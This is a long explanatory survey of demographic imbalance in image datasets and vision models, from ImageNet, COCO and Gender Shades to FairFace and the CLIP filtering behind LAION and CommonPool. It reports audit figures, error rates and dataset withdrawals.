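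Shankar and colleagues then tested how models trained on each dataset handled pictures from other places. They asked crowd workers in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures that matched given labels and came from a community the workers identified with. They also gathered web pictures from 15 countries, focusing on labels for people, such as "bridegroom", "butcher" and "police officer".

Both models gave the correct label a much lower probability for the Hyderabad bridegrooms than for those in the datasets' own test images. The ImageNet model often classified the Hyderabad pictures as chain mail. In the pictures from 15 countries, the Open Images model consistently gave the correct label a high probability for American bridegrooms, but the probability varied widely for bridegrooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan. For some other labels, the results differed little between countries.

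To examine the chain mail errors, Shankar and colleagues mapped which parts of the pictures most influenced the model's answer. The maps highlighted the face in every case they examined, so the model may have been responding to the people's appearance as well as their clothes. The maps cannot confirm this, because they show which areas influenced the model but not what about the face mattered.

The gap may be larger than these tests show. The workers found their pictures through web search, and a classifier had already selected the pictures from the 15 countries, so the tests were less likely to include pictures of bridegrooms that existing software could not recognise at all.

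### Household objects by income and country

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) studied people's belongings rather than people themselves. They used photographs from Dollar Street, a project that sent photographers into homes around the world to record everyday life at different incomes. Their version covered 264 homes in 54 countries. After removing abstract categories such as "most loved item", they had 20,455 images of 117 kinds of household item, including soap, spices, beds and toothbrushes.

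Dollar Street includes households that web scraping would mostly miss. According to *The Dollar Street Dataset*, which describes a later release, it has images from homes with no internet access and incomes as low as $26.99 a month.

DeVries and colleagues tested five commercial systems, from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and a sixth that other researchers had trained on public data. A system's answer counted as correct if a human judge thought any of its top five labels matched the Dollar Street category. All six did better on pictures from richer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States.

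Their examples help explain the gap. The systems labeled a picture of soap from a home in Nepal as food, including cheese and bread. The surroundings helped with soap from a British home, where the labels included "sink", "bathroom accessory" and "soap dispenser". Objects in poorer homes can look different or be kept in different places, such as a toothbrush kept outside a bathroom because the house doesn't have one.

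Some of the gap comes from how Dollar Street names things. Its labels sometimes describe an object's use, so "refrigerator" can mean the pots and pans that a poor household uses to keep things cool. A system that correctly answered "pot" could be marked wrong. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) adds a description of what each thing is for and a name for what the picture shows, so a straw mat labeled "bed" is also recorded as a straw mat. DeVries and colleagues knew about the issue but did not estimate how much of the gap it explained. Their judges were also all in the United States, though the researchers thought this had little effect.

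Country and income are hard to separate because the poorest homes are concentrated in certain countries. DeVries and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 2,221 pictures from India alone. Accuracy still tended to rise with income, so differences between countries cannot be the whole explanation.

They offered two reasons why training data might cause the gap, one of which was geography. They looked up the locations of Flickr pictures in ImageNet, COCO and Open Images, and found few from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to population. This broadly agrees with Shankar and colleagues' results and extends them to COCO, but it also depends on photographs with a known location.

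The other reason was that most dataset builders began with English words. Flickr searches for "wedding" and "spices" brought up visibly different pictures in English and in Hindi. An English query can also miss things that have no English name, such as some kinds of clothing.

Both explanations are plausible, but DeVries and colleagues did not test either by training a model on different data. The companies' training sets were private too, so nobody could check whether they had the same skew as the public ones.

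### The Inclusive Images competition

Google's Inclusive Images competition in 2018 came closer to such a test. Doshi (2018), in *Introducing the Inclusive Images Competition*, said its purpose was to find training methods that work across the world even when the training pictures come mostly from North America and Europe. Entrants had to train their models on Open Images, and Google scored the models on photographs that volunteers in other parts of the world had taken of their surroundings.

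Entrants could not use other datasets, pretrained models or a picture's location, which made it hard to avoid the problem by finding better data. Google used two sets of test pictures with different geographical mixes, which it did not disclose in full. VentureBeat's *Google's Inclusive Images Competition spurs development of less biased image classification AI* (2018) gives their sizes as 32,000 and 100,000. Entrants could submit predictions for the first set repeatedly, but had to hand in a finished model before they saw the second.

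The winners, Ostyakov and Nikolenko (2019), in *Adapting Convolutional Neural Networks for Geographical Domain Shift*, trained several models on 1.7 million Open Images pictures with 7,178 possible labels. They then retuned the models' last layer, which turns what a model has detected into labels. For this they used 1,000 labelled pictures from the first test set, which Google had supplied. The score, called F2, runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision, the share of a model's labels that are right, with recall, the share of the right labels that it finds, and gives recall more weight:

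F2 = (5 × precision × recall) ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

The table gives the scores for groups of their models, with Open Images pictures that they had held back for comparison.

| Tuning of the last layer | Held-back Open Images pictures | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.741 | 0.336 | 0.248 |
| Only the 1,000 new pictures | 0.358 | 0.573 | 0.382 |
| Half new pictures, half Open Images | 0.715 | 0.550 | 0.347 |
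| Winning combination | 0.625 | 0.576 | 0.392 |

Without tuning, the score on the second test set was only a third of that on Open Images. Tuning with a thousand new pictures, less than 0.1% of the number in the training set, raised the second test set's score by about half. Tuning on the new pictures alone badly damaged performance on Open Images, while mixed tuning appeared to preserve most of it. The mixed result may be too favourable, because that tuning drew on the same held-back pictures used to measure performance.

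When Ostyakov and Nikolenko examined the pictures, they found that most categories looked much the same everywhere, so they didn't attribute the drop from 0.741 to 0.248 to geography. The biggest change was in how often each label occurred, and the retuned layer corrected for that. Labelling was also inconsistent. For instance, one picture of public transport had the label "vehicle" and a similar one didn't.

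Their explanation fits the average across thousands of labels better than it fits every label. "Bridegroom" is only one label, so a model could fail on most Indian bridegrooms and barely lower its overall score. Google's demonstration suggests that this kind of failure persisted. VentureBeat reports that an ordinary model trained on Open Images recognised a white bride in a Western dress, but labelled an Asian bride in traditional dress "clothing", "event" and "performance art" and did not detect a person. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI has a culturally biased worldview*, all five of the top entries detected a person in a picture of an Indian bride, but only one recognised her as a bride. These results cover only a couple of pictures, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it was.

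After the competition, Google also tried to improve the data. *Adding Diversity to Images with Open Images Extended* (Batra and Barnes, 2018) announced a collection of additional datasets meant to represent the world better. Prabhu and Birhane put its crowdsourced part at 478,000 images, about a twentieth the size of Open Images. Google researchers later tested a different approach, which was to collect far more web images. Their dataset, WebLI-100B, has 100 billion examples.

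### Why country is only a proxy for race

The country figures are strong evidence that web datasets drew heavily on a few rich countries, but they don't measure what share of the people pictured were white. Many pictures show no people, and a picture's country is at best where it was taken. A photograph of American tourists at the Taj Mahal counts as Indian, and one of an Indian family in London as British.

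Countries are also racially mixed, so whether most faces in a dataset are white depends on who appears in each country's pictures as well as on each country's share of the dataset. Suppose 60% of the faces come from North America and Europe. If 80% of those faces and 20% of the others are white, white people make up 56% of the dataset. If the figures are 60% and 10% instead, they make up 40%.

Selection within a country could skew the result in either direction. American photographs might overrepresent white Americans, which a count by country would miss. Correcting the country shares would not necessarily fix this. A dataset could have the right number of Indian pictures and still show mostly well-off Indian families in large cities, and DeVries and colleagues' results for India give a reason to care about that.

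Researchers can often get the country from information attached to a picture, whereas recording race may mean guessing it from someone's face. Country can also capture differences that race doesn't. An audit might record bridegrooms in Chicago and Addis Ababa as Black, but their clothes and settings could differ so much that a model recognises only one of them.

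## The first head counts, balanced face sets and deleted categories, 2018–2021

Studies of where pictures came from did not show who was in them, and until 2018 researchers had mostly compared datasets by size. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers counted the people in several well-known datasets by skin type, gender and age. They found far more lighter-skinned than darker-skinned people, and most of the datasets also had more men than women. By 2021, one team had published a face dataset balanced by race, ImageNet's builders had deleted most of its categories of people, and the builders of Tiny Images had withdrawn it.

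### Faces used to test software

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, examined two collections of faces that developers used to test their software. IJB-A, a US government benchmark from 2015, contained images of 500 public figures. Its creators aimed for geographic diversity and avoided face detectors, which might miss some kinds of people. Adience had 2,284 people, of whom 2,194 had a picture clear enough to rate.

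One of the two researchers rated each person's skin type from a picture, using the Fitzpatrick scale. They called the three lightest types "lighter" and the other three "darker". Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Only 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru then built a more balanced test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of parliamentarians in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries where women held many seats and where most people had either very dark or very light skin. A dermatologist made the final decision on skin type labels.

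| Test set | People rated | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 500 | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 2,194 | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Pilot Parliaments | 1,270 | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The new benchmark is balanced only by skin type and gender. It includes no countries from Asia or the Americas, and all its images are formal portraits of politicians.

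Buolamwini and Gebru used it to test three commercial systems that label a face male or female. Two came from Microsoft and IBM, and the third from Face++, a Chinese company. These were the error rates:

| System | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
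| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The table's error rate for darker women should be read as the share of them whom a system labelled male, because the published figures are consistent only on that reading. The paper itself defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which for darker women would be the share of "female" labels on darker faces that were wrong.

Poor photographs could have caused some of the errors, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included both lighter and darker people. Microsoft's system mislabelled 23.8% of the darker women and nobody else. The subset had only about 27 lighter women, so the result for them is imprecise, but it had more than 190 darker men, so dark skin alone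 can't explain the failures. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that dark skin may be correlated with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or woman, that were rarer in the training data.

### Test data and training data

*Gender Shades* is strong evidence about test sets. A benchmark with few darker women can hide a high error rate for them. Suppose Microsoft's system made errors at the same four rates on a test set with IJB-A's mix of people. Its overall error rate would be

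0.044 × 20.8% + 0.160 × 6.0% + 0.202 × 1.7% + 0.594 × 0.0% ≈ 2.2%

instead of 6.3%. IBM's would be about 5.1% instead of 12.1%. The systems would be no better, but a customer who saw only the overall score would think they were. (The actual rates on IJB-A could well be higher, since its photographs vary more than official portraits do.)

The study is much weaker evidence about training data. None of the companies disclosed their training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru could not count the people in it. A shortage of darker-skinned women is a plausible cause of the errors, but there are others. Camera makers often set default exposure for lighter skin. The companies also chose the cut-off between "male" and "female", and moving it trades errors on women for errors on men. That could explain part of the gap between men and women, but not why the gap was so much wider among darker-skinned people.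 Face++ and IBM had almost the same error rate for darker-skinned women despite working in different countries. Either their training data had a similar shortage or something besides the data contributed.

The same distinction applies to Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of news photographs used to test face recognition. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2014 estimate by Han and Jain that it was 77.5% male and 83.5% white. They don't say whether the percentages are of people or photographs, which matters because a few people, such as President Bush, appear many times. Either way, the estimate quantifies the builders' warning that the set had relatively few women. A recognition system had recently scored 97.35% on this benchmark, with no breakdown by race or gender.

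### The people in COCO

Developers did train on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes from Flickr. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky counted people in its 2014 validation set, 40,504 images used to check models during development. They left out anyone who took up less than 5,500 pixels (about 74 by 74) because raters would struggle to judge such small figures. This left 28,315 people in 15,762 images. Three crowd workers rated each person's skin type and perceived gender, and could answer "unsure".

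The workers rated 61.0% of the people as lighter and 8.1% as darker. For the other 31%, they were unsure or disagreed. They saw 47.4% as male and 23.7% as female, with no clear answer for about 29%.

The finding about skin is more secure than the one about gender. Even if everyone without a clear rating had darker skin, 61% would still have lighter skin. But if everyone of unclear gender were a woman, women would make up slightly more than half. That is very unlikely, since gender was often unclear because a face was small or hidden, and there is no obvious reason why those faces would all be women's. Counting only clear ratings, 88% of the people had lighter skin and 67% were male.

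Darker women were scarcer than either figure alone would suggest. Zhao and colleagues also classified each image by its most prominent person. Images of men outnumbered images of women by about two to one among lighter people and by more than three to one among darker people. Only 226 of the 15,762 images, or 1.4%, showed darker women.

About 77% of the crowd workers were white and 63% were male, so other raters might have produced different counts. Zhao and colleagues found that when two workers rated the same person, their skin ratings differed by an average of about 0.87 of a step if the workers were of the same race and about 0.86 if they were not. This is good evidence that the workers' race made little difference to their ratings, though the comparison would not reveal a mistake that workers of every race shared.

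In COCO, skin type is also associated with settings and descriptions. Lighter-skinned people appeared more often with furniture and indoor objects, and darker-skinned people with vehicles and outdoor ones. The crowd workers who wrote COCO's captions mentioned race for about 0.54% of people who appeared Black and 0.03% of those who appeared white, an 18-fold difference. Some captions contained racial slurs. Adding more darker-skinned people would not remove any of these patterns unless the new pictures and captions differed from the existing ones.

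Adience, whose pictures also come from Flickr, was 52% female, so the website alone does not determine the share of women. COCO's builders searched for scenes containing particular objects, including sports equipment, which may have brought in more men.

### Software counts of ImageNet

Dulhanty and Wong used software to audit ImageNet in 2019 because having people rate every face in such a large dataset would have been expensive. A detector found the faces, and a model called DEX estimated each person's age and gender. The audit covered the 1.28 million training images in the 1,000-class contest set, which developers used most for pretraining, and about 1.18 million images from ImageNet's categories of people.

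| Share of faces | Contest set | Person categories |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 41.62% | 31.11% |
| Under 15 | 7.08% | 5.00% |
| 60 and over | 1.71% | 4.47% |
| Men aged 15–29 | 27.11% | 24.63% |
| Women among people aged 45–59 | 37% | 18% |

In the person categories, women made up 41% of people aged 15 to 29 but only 18% of those aged 45 to 59.

DEX makes more mistakes about women than men. Dulhanty and Wong tested it on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, where it labelled every man correctly. It was right for 95 to 98% of women with each of the three lighter skin types, but its average for darker women was only 69%. To see how much this matters, let w be the true share of women, a the fraction of women the model labels female, and b the fraction of men it labels female. Then

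measured share = a × w + b × (1 − w)

so w = (measured share − b) ÷ (a − b).

The correction depends on how closely the people in ImageNet resemble those in the test. In the table below, the second row uses DEX's error rates on APPA-REAL, a set of faces with age labels. The third row uses the results for parliamentarians but assumes that 10% of ImageNet's women have darker skin. The last row assumes the same share as in the parliaments, almost half.

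| Assumption about DEX's errors | Women in contest set | Women in person categories |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 41.6% | 31.1% |
| Same as on APPA-REAL | 43.5% | 30.7% |
| Same as for parliamentarians, 10% of women darker | 44.2% | 33.0% |
| Same as for parliamentarians, same mix of women | 49.8% | 37.2% |

The assumption in the last row would nearly close the gender gap in the contest set, but ImageNet probably has a much smaller share of darker-skinned women than the parliaments do, so women's true share is more likely around 44%. In the person categories, women are clearly under-represented under every assumption.

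The distortion is much worse among darker people. In a group of 100 darker women and 100 darker men, DEX would on average report 69 women and 131 men, so the audit would show a shortage of darker women where none existed. Dulhanty and Wong recognised that their counts would be biased and published them as a starting point for audits with fairer models. They did not count people by race or skin type.

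The age figures are uncertain too, because DEX's estimates on APPA-REAL were off by an average of 8.4 years for people over 60, compared with 3.6 years for those aged 15 to 29. If DEX tends to underestimate older people's ages, the share of people over 60 in the contest set is higher than 1.71%.

Prabhu and Birhane counted the people in the contest set again with different software, InsightFace. They found 73,746 men and 26,840 women, a female share of about 27%, compared with 42% in the earlier count. Across ImageNet's categories, the two programs' counts of people had a correlation of 0.97, but their gender scores had a correlation of only 0.72 and their age estimates 0.57. Prabhu and Birhane took this as further evidence that software should not classify people's gender from pictures.

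Both programs also missed most of the faces. Yang, Yau and colleagues, in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, marked 562,626 faces in the contest images in order to blur them. InsightFace found about 101,000 people and DEX about 132,000, though DEX covered only the training images. Many of the missed faces are probably small, blurred or turned away. If women are more common among them than among the detected faces, both audits understate women's share. The audits therefore support the claim that men outnumber women among the clearly visible faces in the contest set, but not a precise percentage for everyone in it.

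### Skin colour in ImageNet's person categories

Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, used crowd workers rather than a face detector to find the people in images, because a detector that worked best for one group would have skewed the count. The workers looked at 100 random images from each of 139 person categories and recorded whether the people who fitted the category had light, medium or dark skin.

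On average, dark skin accounted for 6.2% of the labels in a category, but the share was 66.4% for "rapper", 51.9% for "first lady" and 34.5% for "basketball player". Most of the "first lady" pictures showed Michelle Obama. The average for the other 136 categories works out to about 5.2%.

This figure and COCO's 8.1% are not directly comparable. Yang and colleagues had a separate "medium" group, while Zhao and colleagues divided everyone into lighter and darker. The ImageNet average also gives every category equal weight, however many images it has. Even so, people with dark skin were a small minority in both counts, and both relied on human raters.

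### How FairFace changed the shares

Buolamwini and Gebru's benchmark was too small to train a large model. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, built a training set of 108,501 faces with roughly equal numbers in seven groups: white, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. They started from the US census categories, divided some of them, and dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few pictures of them.

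Kärkkäinen and Joo used race because skin colour could not distinguish some of these groups. When they measured skin colour with software, the results for East Asian and white faces overlapped heavily.

Most of the pictures came from YFCC-100M, a collection of about 100 million photographs and videos from Flickr. Picking faces at random would have been very wasteful. If a group made up 2% of the faces on Flickr, Kärkkäinen and Joo would have had to check about 775,000 faces to find the 15,500 they needed for an equal share. They balanced the groups in stages instead:

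1. They took 7,125 random faces from the whole collection and had crowd workers label their race, gender and age.
2. They used these labels to estimate the racial make-up of each country's pictures.
3. They took more pictures from countries likely to supply the groups they lacked.
4. Once they had enough white faces, they stopped taking pictures from the United States and Europe.

Three workers labelled each face, and at least two had to agree. If all three gave different answers, Kärkkäinen and Joo asked three more workers and discarded the face if those three also disagreed. They then trained a model on the labels and checked by hand every face where the model's answer differed from the workers'.

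This procedure changed the groups' shares, but it also dropped the United States and Europe from its later stages, so Black people in London or Chicago are probably less common in the dataset than in a random sample of Black people on Flickr. The dataset may be balanced by race while race is still closely correlated with country.

To test whether balancing helped, Kärkkäinen and Joo trained the same kind of model separately on FairFace and on three older datasets, then tested the models on faces from tweets, news outlets and pictures of protests. Of the older datasets, LFWA+ is a version of Labeled Faces in the Wild with extra labels, and UTKFace combines earlier datasets with pictures from web searches. The table gives the models' average accuracy in labeling gender.

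| Training set | Approximate faces | White | Non-white | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 108,000 | 96.2% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 95.9% |
| FairFace, reduced | 9,000 | 92.9% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| UTKFace | 20,000 | 91.0% | 88.7% | 84.3% | 93.1% |
| LFWA+ | 13,000 | 85.0% | 81.5% | 62.0% | 94.3% |
| CelebA | 200,000 | 88.4% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 82.9% |

A model trained on 9,000 FairFace faces gave better overall results than one trained on CelebA's 200,000, so size was not the main reason for FairFace's advantage. Kärkkäinen and Joo had chosen pictures mainly to balance race, but the gap between men and women narrowed the most. A model trained on LFWA+, which is mostly male, often labelled women as men, while one trained on CelebA, which has more pictures of women, made more mistakes about men. The gaps between white and non-white faces were only 2 to 4 points to begin with,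 so racial balance had less room to improve them.

Results for some groups were much worse than the averages across all non-white people. The LFWA+ model correctly labelled only 43.2% of Black women, while the FairFace model correctly labelled 91.7%.

The datasets also differ in how varied their photographs are and how carefully people checked the labels. Kärkkäinen and Joo had crowd workers label the test pictures too, which may have favoured a model trained on similar labels. Later experiments isolate the effect of balance by changing each group's share of a single dataset.

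Including equal numbers of faces from each race did not make the model equally good at recognising them. It correctly labelled 92.8% of white faces but only 37.6% of Southeast Asian and 24.7% of Latino ones. Changing the data may not fix some of these errors, because people grouped as "Latino" vary widely in appearance. The errors matter beyond this dataset because other researchers have used classifiers trained on FairFace to count people in much larger collections.

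### Diversity in Faces and the limits of a licence

IBM also used YFCC-100M to study how faces vary. *Diversity in Faces* (2019) describes a dataset of about a million faces with measurements from ten "coding schemes", or numerical ways of describing a face. IBM's researchers argued that fair face recognition required a sample with enough coverage and balance, but acknowledged that Flickr's users were a skewed group. Kärkkäinen and Joo report that FairFace, though much smaller, was more balanced by race. IBM's main contribution was therefore to measure the variety in a large collection rather than to equalise the groups.

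IBM's dataset soon led to a dispute over consent. Like Google with Open Images, IBM had relied on Creative Commons licences, which photographers can grant without asking the people in their pictures. Prabhu and Birhane compare this with a 2007 dispute over a schoolgirl's picture on a Virgin Mobile billboard. They also quote the Creative Commons organisation's warning that copyright is a poor tool for protecting privacy.

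IBM's approach has some merit, because researchers cannot test whether face recognition works for everyone without pictures of many kinds of people, and asking a million strangers for permission would be very difficult. But these reasons equally support paying a smaller number of willing participants. A dataset meant to reduce harm to under-represented people also has a particular problem if it collects more of their pictures without consent.

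According to Prabhu and Birhane, Diversity in Faces and another Flickr face dataset, MegaFace, were deleted after investigations into them. The deletions did not change the demographic makeup of other datasets, and they made auditing harder. Dulhanty and Wong had planned to use the gender labels in Diversity in Faces to improve the classifier that failed so often on darker-skinned women.

The same objection applies to FairFace. Kärkkäinen and Joo used only pictures whose licences allowed commercial use and modification, but those licences do not show that the people pictured agreed.

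### Which of ImageNet's person categories should remain

ImageNet took 2,832 categories for people from WordNet. Yang and colleagues, who included two of ImageNet's original builders, reviewed these in two steps. In the first step, twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 categories that could cause offence. The Art Newspaper (2019) reports that 438 of these were offensive in any context, while the other 1,155 were "sensitive", meaning that they could offend depending on how someone used them. The first group included slurs, and the second included labels for religion or sexual orientation.

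Crowd workers then rated how easily each of the remaining 1,239 categories brought a picture to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). "Rock star" scored 4.86 and "hobbyist" 1.20. Only 158 categories scored at least 4, and Yang and colleagues recommended training models on those alone.

The second step was needed because a search engine returns images even for a word that has no typical appearance. A photograph usually can't show that someone is from the Bahamas, but ImageNet's "Bahamian" pictures mostly showed people in traditional costume, which crowd workers accepted because they were the most distinctive. The test was imperfect, since "daughter" scored 5.0 even though daughters share no visible trait except being female.

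Much of the public first heard about these labels from *ImageNet Roulette*, an artwork by Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen that applied ImageNet's person categories to visitors' photographs. In September 2019, ImageNet's team announced that it would remove 600,040 images, and the artists then said the artwork had "achieved its aims". The publicity may have affected the timing of the announcement, but the revision had started before the artwork attracted wide attention. According to Yang and colleagues, their project began in September 2018, and the team stopped people downloading the full dataset in January 2019.

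The ImageNet team removed 2,702 person categories, leaving about 130 (ImageNet, 2021). The contest set kept all 1,000 categories because only three were for people: "scuba diver", "bridegroom" and "baseball player". Models pretrained on the contest set therefore learned from the same mix of people as before. The team also made a version with blurred faces, which protects privacy and lowers accuracy only slightly but doesn't change who is in the pictures.

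Deleting the categories may have shifted the shares in the full dataset, although it was not an attempt to balance them. Dulhanty and Wong had found relatively few women in the person categories, so removing most of those categories may have raised women's overall share. But the reviewers treated labels for race and nationality as sensitive, and removing such categories also removes pictures that the builders had collected by searching for people from particular groups. The team's announcement includes no new count, so the net effect is unknown.

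### Rebalancing by removing pictures

Yang and colleagues also proposed a tool to change the shares of demographic groups within a category. A user would choose the category and a target, such as equal numbers of men and women, and the tool would leave out enough pictures of the larger group to reach that target. It would also leave out 10% of the smallest group, so that nobody could work out the label of a missing picture with certainty.

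Suppose a category has 1,000 pictures of one person each, and 62 of the people have dark skin. To give light, medium and dark skin equal shares, the tool would keep about 56 pictures from each group, or 167 in total, and remove more than 80% of the pictures. The share of dark-skinned people would rise from 6.2% to a third, but their number would fall from 62 to about 56.

Balancing can remove many pictures from a category that may already be small. Yang and colleagues calculated that the tool could balance 131 categories by gender, 117 by skin colour and 81 by age, but only one attribute at a time, because balancing two at once would leave too few pictures.

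Yang and colleagues considered searching for more pictures of the missing groups, but search engines were part of the problem, so they doubted this would work well. They also decided against publishing the labels for individual pictures, since a wrong label could distress the person shown. That concern is reasonable, but it means other researchers can't use the labels to measure a model's errors by group. The tool may never have reached the public either. The project's web page links to the paper but not to the tool, and the 2021 announcement doesn't mention the tool.

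### The end of Tiny Images

Tiny Images got its offensive labels from the same source as ImageNet, but nobody had reviewed them before Prabhu and Birhane did in 2020. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that nearly 2,000 images were labelled with the N-word, and others with terms such as "child molester". Its creators apologised, took the dataset offline and asked researchers to delete their copies.

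They could have removed only the offensive categories, as ImageNet's team did. But in a statement that The Next Web (2020) reprinted, they explained that the dataset was too large, and its pictures too small, for people to inspect it reliably. Deleting only the worst labels would have left other offensive pictures under harmless labels. The pictures' small size, which made them hard to check, had saved disk space in 2008.

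The withdrawal removed about 18 million pictures of people from public use without producing a more balanced replacement. It also made a proper count of those people much less likely, though their faces were so small that they would have been hard to classify anyway. The same labels remained in other datasets. Prabhu and Birhane found that Tencent ML-Images, a dataset of 18 million pictures that also took its labels from WordNet, contained at least 315 of the categories that ImageNet's team had flagged.

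## Image-text pairs and the filters that select them, 2021–2024

ImageNet, Tiny Images and JFT-300M all sorted pictures into fixed lists of categories. From 2021, the builders of the largest datasets instead kept each picture with text that accompanied it on the web. They no longer needed a list of nouns, or crowd workers to check labels. But much of the text had little to do with the picture, so they used software to discard most of the pairs. That software affected which people remained in the dataset.

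The best-known early example is CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI looked for pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 search queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. The total was about 400 million pairs, or 800 per query on average. The cap stops a few popular subjects from filling the dataset, but it has no effect on which people appear under each subject. OpenAI has not released the pairs.

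### What CLIP learns

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Software then compares a picture's embedding x with a text's embedding y by calculating their cosine similarity:

similarity = (x · y) ÷ (‖x‖ × ‖y‖)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher number means a better fit. Training uses a batch of pairs at a time. A batch of three pairs, for example, gives nine combinations of picture and text: the three original pairs and six mismatches. The training software adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of the original pairs and lower that of the mismatches.

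A trained CLIP model can then sort pictures into new categories without labelled examples. A developer writes a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a whippet", and the model assigns each picture to the category whose text is most similar to it. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, up from 11.5% for earlier work.

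CLIP learns the connections between words and pictures that are common in its training data, including prejudiced ones. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, note that when OpenAI tested CLIP on FairFace, the model gave about 14% of Black faces degrading labels, such as the names of animals. This matters for later datasets because their builders used CLIP's similarity scores to choose which image-text pairs to keep.

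### One picture's route into LAION

LAION, a non-profit organisation, wanted to give researchers a public equivalent of OpenAI's data. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) describes LAION's first dataset, which had 413 million image-text pairs. LAION-5B followed with 5.85 billion. If a wedding photographer in Lagos puts a picture of a bride on her website, the picture has to get through several steps to reach LAION-5B.

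First, Common Crawl, an American non-profit that archives web pages, has to copy the page an image appears on. Its recent snapshots each hold about 3 billion pages. This step excludes pictures people share only in private messages, and nobody appears to have measured whose faces it leaves out.

The picture also needs alt-text, a description in the page's code that screen readers read aloud to blind people and search engines use. Birhane and colleagues cite research that found alt-text on only about half the images on some reputable, busy websites, and in 0.1% of 9.2 million tweets. The requirement probably favours shops and picture agencies, which gain from appearing in search results, over families who post their own photographs. This is an inference, because the research did not examine who was pictured.

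Software then sorts the text into English, another language, or no clear language. This step removes no pairs, but many developers train only on the English part, which has 2.32 billion pairs. More than 100 other languages have 2.26 billion pairs combined. Chinese makes up 6.3% of those, or about 142 million, so LAION-5B has about 16 English pairs for every Chinese one. If the photographer in Lagos wrote her alt-text in Yoruba, her picture would be missing from an English-only model's training data.

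Next, the software downloads the picture and discards pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data. The text rule is stricter for Chinese, in which "wedding photograph" takes only three characters. The software also removes duplicates. For LAION-400M, it identified them by web address and alt-text, so a picture that many websites have copied can remain in the dataset many times. This presumably gives celebrities and stock-photo models extra weight. Both effects on who appears in the dataset are plausible, but neither seems to have been measured.

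The CLIP filter comes next, and it removes far more than the other checks. LAION-400M's builders chose to keep pairs that scored at least 0.3 after looking at examples. For LAION-5B, they set the threshold at 0.28 for English and 0.26 for everything else, which they scored with a multilingual version of CLIP. This step removed around 90% of some 50 billion images. The bride's picture stays only if CLIP scores it as a good match for its alt-text. An ImageNet model had often labelled bridegrooms from Hyderabad "chain mail", so CLIP could plausibly give a low score to a picture of a Nigerian bride in traditional dress.

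Birhane and colleagues use a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins to show how a threshold can fail. CLIP scored a caption calling her an astronaut at 0.28 and one calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit at 0.31. Only the second would have passed LAION-400M's threshold. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second caption also mentions her smile and jumpsuit, which are visible in the picture. The example shows that the filter can drop a correct caption and keep an insulting one, but not how often this happens.

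LAION also used CLIP embeddings to remove illegal images. It only tagged pornography and other offensive content, and left users to decide whether to exclude it. Birhane and colleagues found 37,769 captions in LAION-400M that contained "Latina". About 28% of these pairs also had a term such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption or web address, and LAION's tag marked fewer than a tenth of those as unsafe. The 28% may be too high because the terms included "hot", which is also part of "photo" and "hotel". But many of the search results the researchers looked at for "Latina" and similar words clearly came from pornographic sites.

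Keeping these pictures associates Latina women with pornography, but removing them reduces the number of Latina women in the dataset, and apparently no one has measured by how much. Failing to remove illegal images had more serious consequences. LAION-5B went offline in December 2023 after a researcher identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it.

### Who passed the filter in CommonPool

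Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, measured the effect of a CLIP filter on different groups. They used CommonPool, the raw material for DataComp, a competition to find the best ways of filtering image-text data. The full CommonPool has 12.8 billion pairs. Hong and colleagues took its 12.8-million-pair version and, like DataComp's organisers, kept the 30% with the highest CLIP scores. They then calculated each group's pass rate, the percentage of its pairs that the filter kept. A pass rate changes a group's share as follows:

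share after = share before × group's pass rate ÷ overall pass rate

CommonPool has no information about the people in it, so Hong and colleagues had to guess at groups from the text, images and websites.

The first analysis was a search of the text for identity words, leaving out "black" and "white", which mostly described clothes. Pairs with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed the filter much less often than pairs with other identity words. The filter also changed which words appeared together. Captions with "technology" or "person" passed more often if they also had a word for men, and captions with "queen" or "girl" passed more often with a word for women.

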